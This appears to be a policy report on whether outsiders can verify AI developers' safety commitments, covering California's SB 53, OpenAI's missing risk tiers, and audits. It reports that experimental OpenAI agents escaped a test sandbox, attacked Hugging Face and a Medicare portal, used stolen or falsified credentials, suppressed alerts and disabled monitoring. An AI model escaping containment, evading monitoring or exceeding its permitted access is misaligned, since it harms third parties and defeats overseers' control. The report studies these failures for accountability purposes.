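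Outsiders can check whether external testing took place more easily than they can check how thorough it was. One of the White House pledges covers external "red-teaming", in which outside testers try to make a model do dangerous things. A system card that names a testing organisation gives readers good reason to think that a test took place, because the organisation could contradict a false statement. But the card may give the same two lines to a test lasting an afternoon as to one lasting two months. Readers also need to know whether the testers had the final model or an early version, and whether the company could stop them publishing.

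Containment is the clearest example of a commitment that outsiders can check only after it fails. OpenAI says that it runs models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and restricts their outgoing connections by default. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. Agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If so, an affected third party noticed the failure before people with inside access did. Until then, outsiders had only a general description of the sandbox, which could not show them whether it worked.

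Promises about internal monitoring are also narrower than they may seem. The processes in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses only internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight. An outsider can't tell which cases these are, so it is hard to say even what OpenAI has promised about internal models.

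A promise to hold back a dangerous model is nearly impossible for an outsider to check, because the company decides whether the condition for holding it back has been met. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. When it releases a model, readers can infer that it judged the remaining risk acceptable, but they would catch a breach only if the company announced that the risk was too high and released the model anyway. A delay also proves little, because the model may have failed a safety test or the company may have been short of computer chips.

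There is usually no public record of whether a company has kept a commitment of money or computing time. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control highly capable AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Press reports that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, said the team had never received close to that share. Outsiders could see the team's papers, but they couldn't check the pledge because only insiders knew how many chips the team had.

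SB 53 requires incident reports only above a certain threshold, and they go to the state, not the public. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell below that threshold. An outsider therefore can't conclude from the lack of a public report that there was no incident.

Employees are therefore the most important witnesses to whether developers keep the commitments in the lower half of the table. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against some staff who report catastrophic dangers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law now protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices that nobody is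 reading the monitoring alerts may not be covered. California's general employment law does protect workers who report something they reasonably believe is illegal. But many dangerous shortcuts are legal, and the engineer would have to know whether this one is before speaking up.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Its evidence was documents that anyone can download. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, which set risk tiers from one to three. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project,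 said companies may choose their own rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

To check this, an outsider first has to establish what OpenAI promised. OpenAI names four categories of severe risk in the framework but defines tiers for only three. It defines none for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach to that risk still exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI says it records its assessment results in a model report, its term for the report SB 53 requires, and publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". It never explicitly says that it will publish a tier for every model. The allegation is therefore stronger for some categories than for others.

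| Risk category | Did OpenAI define tiers? | How strong is the allegation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, such as automated hacking | Yes | Moderate: no tier appeared, but OpenAI published a cyber rating under its Preparedness Framework |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Moderate: no tier appeared, but the Preparedness Framework also covers biological risk |
| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | No | Weak: there was no tier to assign |
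| Loss of control, where people can't reliably direct or shut down a model | Yes, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory | Strong: no tier appeared, and the Preparedness Framework has no such category |

The gap on loss of control is the serious one. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed the three models for loss of control, there should be a public summary. If it didn't assess them, it seems not to have followed its framework. The Preparedness Framework covers one part of this danger, AI that improves itself, but leaves out others, such as a model that deceives the people overseeing it. OpenAI's own escaped models had illustrated the danger of loss of control in July.

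OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices aligned with specific legal requirements. This reasonably explains why the system cards use the older scale, because a company that has just rated a model's hacking ability on one scale may see little point in rating it again on another. It doesn't explain where the assessment of loss of control is, since the older scale has no category for it. OpenAI may have published the details elsewhere, as the words "or in other reporting" allow, but it did not point to such a document in its reported reply.

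An outsider can get this far in an afternoon using public documents. Going further requires inside access, because those documents are consistent with two explanations. OpenAI may have assessed each model thoroughly for loss of control and left the result out of the system card, which would be a paperwork failure, or it may have made no such assessment, which would be a safety failure.

No authority appears to have acted on the missing tiers by early December 2026. California's attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53, may seek up to $1 million per violation, so OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if a court treated each release as one violation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that in late September the office demanded information about incidents involving OpenAI's models, while also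 monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. But the title page of its November lawsuit against the company cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and the complaint opens with failures of containment and monitoring.

Anyone could see that the tiers were missing, but a nonprofit found the omission, and the state pursued the hidden failure after an attack exposed it. This case therefore doesn't fit the idea that authorities simply pursue whatever is easiest to witness. It is closer to the case of the overdue clinical trial results, which the FDA seldom pursued.

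### Why a stated tier is harder to judge than a missing one

If OpenAI had printed "Loss of control: Tier 1" in each system card, The Midas Project would have had nothing to complain about. But readers would have learned little about the models unless they trusted the rating.

Under the framework, OpenAI runs automated tests before release as proxies for a dangerous ability, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It then considers the scores alongside expert testing, outside consultations and the quality of the tests, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". This is sensible because a single score can mislead, but it means an outsider who had every score still couldn't work out what the tier should be.

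Test scores depend on how hard the testers try. In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, a company sets its warning level at 50 solved. Its testers give the model basic tools, and it solves 38. A more determined team gives the same model better tools and more time, and it solves 61. Both results are genuine, but the system card reports only the first, so readers will think the model is well short of the warning level. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its framework, which treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

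Outsiders can test the model after release, but that doesn't fully replace the company's own tests. The released version has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so if it fails a hacking task, outsiders may not know whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. They can sometimes get the model to do something that its stated tier rules out, which proves that the rating was too low. Proving that a rating was right is much harder, because another tester could always succeed where earlier ones failed.

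Ratings can also be too high, sometimes deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability for the first time. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published that September, concluded that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, defined as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two ratings look to a reader like points on the same scale, even though OpenAI assigned the first as a precaution and only the second as a finding.

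The precautionary rating led to an earlier dispute with the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk accompanied long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the model had not shown such autonomy in testing.

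An outsider can assess only one of the two claims in that reply. Anyone can read the framework and form a view about what it means, but the best evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy was in OpenAI's own test results. The February dispute therefore depended largely on a fact outsiders couldn't see. The September accusation was easier to make and harder to answer because it was about a missing page.

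More outsiders are gaining access to AI companies. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors can look into several of the commitments in the lower half of the table that the public can't check. How much the public learns depends on what access the assessors get and what they may publish.

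### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check a whole set of commitments from outside. It scores all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledges to the White House. Because the pledges were often vague, the paper first breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For the commitment on model weights, for example, it looks for evidence of cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

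They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, including blog posts, research papers and system cards, with some help from an AI search tool. A company scored 1 on an indicator if these documents showed that it had kept that part of the pledge, and 0 if not. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis didn't count. With 16 companies and 30 indicators, this made 480 scores.

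The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, came last with 13 per cent, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points. The average implies a total of about eight points out of a possible 48, so even these five earned only about half of the points available to them.

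The study measured what companies disclosed, so it can't show that they leave their model weights unprotected. A company may guard its weights extremely well and say nothing, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues make this point, and also note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could fully keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

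Some of the zeros may also come from pledges that did not suit the company. A firm with few model weights of its own, for example, has little to report about protecting them. Wang and colleagues point out that the same commitments went to firms with very different businesses, some of which largely do not develop models.

A company's silence is still evidence about its security, though usually weak. Suppose 50 companies protect their model weights well and 50 protect them badly. If 20 of the careful companies and five of the careless ones publish convincing evidence that their weights are well protected, 75 companies are silent, and 30 of those, or 40 per cent, are careful. Learning that a company has published nothing should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50 to 40 per cent, which is far from showing that it is negligent. If careful companies had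 stronger reasons to keep quiet than careless ones did, silence could even be a good sign.

A high score has the opposite weakness. Scorers award each point based on the company's own documents, and nobody inspects what those documents describe. One indicator is whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which a company can claim in a blog post but only the teams could confirm. Wang and colleagues see some fairness in using only the companies' own publications, since every company controls what it discloses and therefore its score. That control also means that the easiest way for a company to raise its score is to write more. The nursing homes had to shift effort into the care they were scored on, but an AI company could improve its score without changing how it handles any of its models.

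Even so, the study shows that the pledges were badly designed. The companies made their promises in public, but the White House gave the public no way to check whether they kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as evidence, and that companies report on each one, perhaps six months after signing. They also think companies could disclose somewhat more without hurting their security or profits. For instance, a company could say how many employees can copy the weights of its best model. That number would be of little use to a thief, and readers could track it from year to year.

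### What independent ratings add

Several groups turn this kind of evidence into grades. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts graded eight developers for the December 2025 edition, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

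Grades like these help readers compare what companies say and notice what they leave out. But they combine a judgement of how much a company has disclosed with a judgement of how much the panel thinks a responsible company ought to do. Someone who considers the extreme risks remote could read the same documents and give much higher marks. The December 2025 grades are also a year old. They came out before SB 53 took effect and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, and they cover none of the models in the Midas Project's complaints.

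Newer ratings may come from people with a stronger stake in the answer. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, grades OpenAI on its agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The agreement required the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to appoint, within a year, one more director who does not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of 11. An outsider can easily check all of this. The critics also suggest that the appointment looked more like a public relations move than good governance, because it came soon after the attack on Hugging Face. They may be right, but outsiders can't tell from the public record why the board chose that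 moment.

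## What have authorities acted on in AI so far?

Authorities faced two AI failures in 2026 that differed in how easily people could witness them. In January, X's chatbot, Grok, edited photographs to undress people for anyone who asked, and the results appeared in public. In July, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, and OpenAI said its staff did not notice. If authorities are more likely to act on violations that anyone can witness, we would expect them to have acted sooner on Grok, and perhaps never on the OpenAI attack.

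### Pictures on public display

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less clothing. The edited picture appeared in the same public thread, where the woman, her employer or any reporter could see it. The thread also showed who had requested the picture and which software had made it, so a screenshot was enough to identify the harm, attribute it and largely prove it.

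Outsiders could even estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's pictures and put the total at about three million in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Governments reacted within days.

| Date in January 2026 | Authority | First step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
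| 2nd | India's information technology ministry | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | Information technology law |
| 10th and 11th | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok | National rules on online content |
| 12th | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X | Online Safety Act |
| 14th to 16th | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then told xAI, Grok's developer, to stop | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material |
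| 26th | European Commission | Opened an inquiry into Grok and X's recommender systems | Digital Services Act |

By the middle of the month X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

An investigation is much easier to open than to finish, and the Commission's was still unfinished more than ten months later. The pictures prove the harm, and X's failure to mention Grok in its risk reports strengthens the Commission's case, but X can still dispute what it knew and which precautions were reasonable.

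The episode shows only that visible harm gets attention quickly. The quick response does not show an *enforcement tilt* either, because sexual images of children, or of women who never agreed to them, are a serious harm that warrants speed.

### A new ban and a long delay

The pictures also changed European law. When they began to spread, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, did not specifically ban software that digitally undresses people in images. In 2026 legislators banned these "nudification" apps through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July, and the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission and the National Law Review.

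The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure a person can oversee the system. Most were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

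On 19 November 2025, more than a month before Grok's pictures started to spread, the Commission proposed delaying duties whose breach is hard to prove. Legislators later added to the bill a ban whose breach is easy to prove, so the ban cannot have been the reason for the delay.

The official reason was that preparations were late. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would follow to comply, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. Dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, so lobbying probably played a part.

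There may still be an indirect link with proof. A ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs doesn't need a technical standard, because an official can upload a photograph of a consenting adult and look at the result, although in most countries nobody may lawfully run that test with a photograph of a child. A duty to keep a hiring system "appropriately" accurate does need one, because until someone defines "appropriately", neither the company nor the regulator can tell whether the system complies. Such rules are slower to start as well as harder to enforce. But the Commission's stated concern was that companies could not prepare in time, not that regulators would be unable to prove a breach.

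The delay will also distort the enforcement record. In 2027 European authorities may well punish nudification apps, but for most of the year they will have no power to punish breaches of the high-risk duties. A count of that year's cases would tilt strongly towards a visible violation because of when the duties become enforceable.

### An attack that its victim discovered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, working with little human direction in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of them got out and attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers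 to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

The damage was small, but the way the attack came to light is more worrying. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General quotes this account as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. The account is awkward for OpenAI because not knowing about the attack is also its best defense against a charge of hiding it.

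OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press) and published a longer report on 26 August.

Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to detect and investigate an intruder. Other victims may be less able to, and can go months without hearing of an escape. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to the trade publication Information Age. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

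### What California is suing over

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation by early September, about six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The lawsuit came less than 17 weeks after the announcement, which is quick for a case about a company's internal testing. The office moved faster on Grok, taking about three weeks to open its investigation and two more days to tell xAI to stop.

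Bonta's office also already knew OpenAI well, which may have let it act sooner than an authority less familiar with the company. It had spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plan to restructure and had won concessions meant to ensure that safety would be a priority, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The resulting agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico.

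The suit uses two laws that are older and much broader than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, traditionally through acts such as blocking a road or polluting a river. *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post by Vinyas (2026) on the forum LessWrong, sets out the claims, and the table below adds where most of the evidence is likely to be.

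| Claim | What California alleges | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practices | OpenAI made misleading public statements about safety, and its agents entered other systems through impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials | The statements are public, and victims have records of the break-ins, but OpenAI has the records of its safeguards |
| Unfair practices | OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk | Mostly inside OpenAI |
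| Public nuisance | OpenAI's models broke into other computer systems, and its testing endangers the public | Victims can show past break-ins, but the continuing danger depends on OpenAI's current safeguards |

To win on the misleading statements, California has to show that OpenAI's actual testing differed from what it told the public. The statements are easy to prove because OpenAI published its assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The attack provides some of the evidence about the actual testing, since an environment that hundreds of agents escaped was plainly not secure enough.

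Still, an escape in July doesn't prove that a description written months earlier was misleading at the time. California therefore also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Ignoring signs is much worse than missing them, and probably only OpenAI's internal messages can show which happened. The state may not need to prove which it was for every claim, because under the Unfair Competition Law a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

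California also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out some protections during training and experiments. The ordinary reason to do this is that a test of what a model can do is worth little if the model refuses the task. But it makes containing the test more important. The state argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable", a phrase Lecher (2026) also highlights in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

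Suing over public statements to reach hidden conduct resembles using a proxy rule. The statements were more closely tied to the hidden conduct than Al Capone's tax evasion was to his other crimes, because they were about the same safeguards that failed.

This approach gives companies a reason to say less. OpenAI provided much of the material for the case by describing its safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta also cites the company's later disclosures that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. It would have been harder to bring a case against a developer that had published nothing. SB 53 keeps developers from staying completely silent, but they can still word their disclosures vaguely.

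### Why SB 53 is missing

SB 53 appears neither on the complaint's title page nor in Vinyas's list of the claims. That doesn't quite rule out a claim based on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. The breach Vinyas lists under the Unfair Competition Law is public nuisance.

The omission of SB 53 is a little surprising, because California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and not following its internal policies, which resembles what SB 53 forbids. But SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The older law has no such threshold, and the state's lawyers know from decades of court decisions what they have to prove. A first case under a new law also carries extra risk, and SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven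 months when California sued.

The choice of law affects the penalty. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while California is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

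A court could instead count misleading messages. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The number of misleading communications determined the number of violations. By that method, 100,000 misleading messages from OpenAI would cost the two defendants $500 million. The danger of OpenAI's testing would hardly affect the fine, which would depend mostly on how many people the company had reassured.

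The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. A court order to change its testing would probably matter more than the fine, because it would directly address the hidden failure.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's account of the complaint puts the number of such incidents OpenAI had made public at only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of incident, the public knew of about a third of them.

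At the press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The complaint describes several serious incidents, including an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems. But the 80 may not all be similar attacks, since an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have could also count as a loss of control. OpenAI may also have had a sensible rule for which incidents to publish. The total leaves out any escape that nobody at OpenAI noticed.

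California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives the state's side of this dispute. Johnson had asked OpenAI for comment.

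The investigation seems to have produced some information, because the complaint's figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI and was not public. Vinyas notes that the case differs from other recent state lawsuits against the company because it rests partly on the attorney general's own inquiries. Vinyas also considers the obstruction claim "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI has publicly stressed the importance of transparency.

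OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He didn't address the figure of 80 in the reported statement. Both sides could be partly right about the subpoenas, since a company can publish a lot and still give investigators little beyond what is already public.

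The argument that other labs have the same problem has some support. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law on 12 November, four days before the state did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote counts. Press reports attribute both to Anthropic's models. If such failures are common, the case that OpenAI was unusually careless is weaker, but a misleading statement would still be misleading.

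To sue under this law, private parties such as the nonprofits, unlike the state, must show that they lost money or property themselves. Someone merely exposed to a hidden danger has usually lost neither, so enforcement before an accident depends heavily on public officials.

No court appears to have ruled on California's allegations by early December 2026. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, reports only that Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due yet.

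### The Federal Trade Commission and other states

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is also looking at AI safety. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October) noted that reports of a wider FTC inquiry had appeared the day before California announced its subpoena. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had served subpoenas on Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

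The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, much as California is. It has not announced a finding against either company. But demanding internal documents and sworn testimony is a slow way to investigate, so the inquiry doesn't fit a simple preference for easy cases.

Most of the other state cases against OpenAI concern harm that ChatGPT users or their families could see. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit filed on 1 June with ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General alleges that minors have become addicted to a tool that imitates human compassion. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October, accusing the company of harms including hurting children and giving dangerous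 medical advice.

Nine of these ten state lawsuits are about harm to users, and only California's is about hidden testing. But the eight October suits were coordinated, used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages. If they count as one decision, the ratio falls from nine to one to two to one. With so few independent decisions, the size of the imbalance depends almost entirely on how one counts them. The suits also allege serious harm, namely that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or others.

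### Detection, priorities or law?

The two main episodes differ in how authorities learned of the problem more than in whether they cared about it.

| | Grok's images | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Edited pictures in public threads | A break-in, visible to the victim |
| Who noticed first | Users and the people pictured | Hugging Face |
| Time until California opened an investigation | About three weeks after the pictures began to spread | About six weeks after OpenAI's announcement |
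| Main laws | Online safety law and laws on sexual deepfakes | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Position in early December 2026 | EU ban in force, Commission inquiry open | Lawsuit filed, no ruling |

Failure to detect fits OpenAI's case best of the three rival explanations. OpenAI had full access to its own test environment and, by its account, still missed the escape. California had no way to observe the environment. Once Hugging Face had noticed the attack and OpenAI had announced it, California acted within weeks. The agents had allegedly been escaping before then, but no authority acted, apparently because none knew.

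Weak priorities are a less convincing explanation. Bonta's office took on a difficult case against a wealthy company, and Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that it had already planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office also pursued Grok in January and OpenAI in September, and nothing suggests that the first case delayed the second. Priorities may better explain why no authority appears to have acted on the missing risk tiers, though the office may reasonably have judged that escaped agents mattered more than an omission from a system card.

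The law is the hardest of the three to assess. For Grok, authorities already had laws against the images, and the EU added a ban on the software within a year. For OpenAI, California found two old laws broad enough to sue under, but no judge has yet decided whether they cover unsafe testing. If a court accepts the fraud claim over misleading assurances but rejects the nuisance claim, the state can punish a developer for what it said about its tests but may struggle to control the tests themselves. Barmann notes that a national AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support was still before Congress in November.

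The attack also reached court under conditions that may not often recur. The victim noticed it and identified the source, and the company responsible then admitted what had happened. If the agents had broken into a small firm with nobody watching its servers, there might have been no lawsuit. Nobody knows how many cases like that exist, and even if only one in fifty hidden failures led to a lawsuit, that one would be the case people heard about. Two well-known episodes can therefore show that an authority can act on a hidden failure, but not how often it does.

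The unpublished incidents, which number at least 53 by the state's figures, would be a better sample. The lawsuit gives California new legal ways to demand the records, which could show how many escapes outsiders noticed and how many harmed anyone, though they would cover only the escapes OpenAI caught.

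## Can audits and reporting duties make hidden failures provable?

Much of what California knows about OpenAI's escaped agents came from the company they attacked or from OpenAI itself. To get evidence of hidden failures without waiting for a victim, an authority can require an *audit*, in which an independent party with access to non-public information examines an organisation against a stated standard. It can also require the organisation to report its own failures. Both depend on people telling the truth when lying would benefit them more, and the best evidence on how to get them to do so comes from factories in India.

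### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and the chimney, and sent their readings to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports.

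In practice, a plant could buy a favorable audit report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

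Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement, with the regulator's help, at 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants to operate under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
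| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the re-checks |

Late in the second year the colleges also re-checked a sample of the ordinary audits without telling the auditors. Of these, 29 per cent falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, the share of false passes fell by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. Audit firms working under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them.

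About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the money and still take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable whatever the re-checks find. And auditors whose fees don't cover the cost of taking measurements will be tempted to invent them, no matter who appointed them.

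Re-checks don't have to be very frequent. If an audit team falsifies four reports and each has a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one of them is re-checked is 59 per cent. If it falsifies 15, the chance is 96 per cent. An auditor who lies habitually is therefore much easier to catch than a plant that breaks the rules once.

The reform left some problems unsolved. About three plants in ten still filed no audit in either year. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day, much as American nursing homes add staff for an inspection. The experiment also concerned a quantity that a second team could measure again about ten days later, with the same technology, and compare with a legal limit, and many safety properties can't be checked that way.

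### Four levels of audit for AI companies

In January 2026, researchers from more than 20 organisations proposed a system of audits for frontier AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They define such an audit as rigorous checking by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. At the time, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

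The proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much they can rely on an audit's conclusion.

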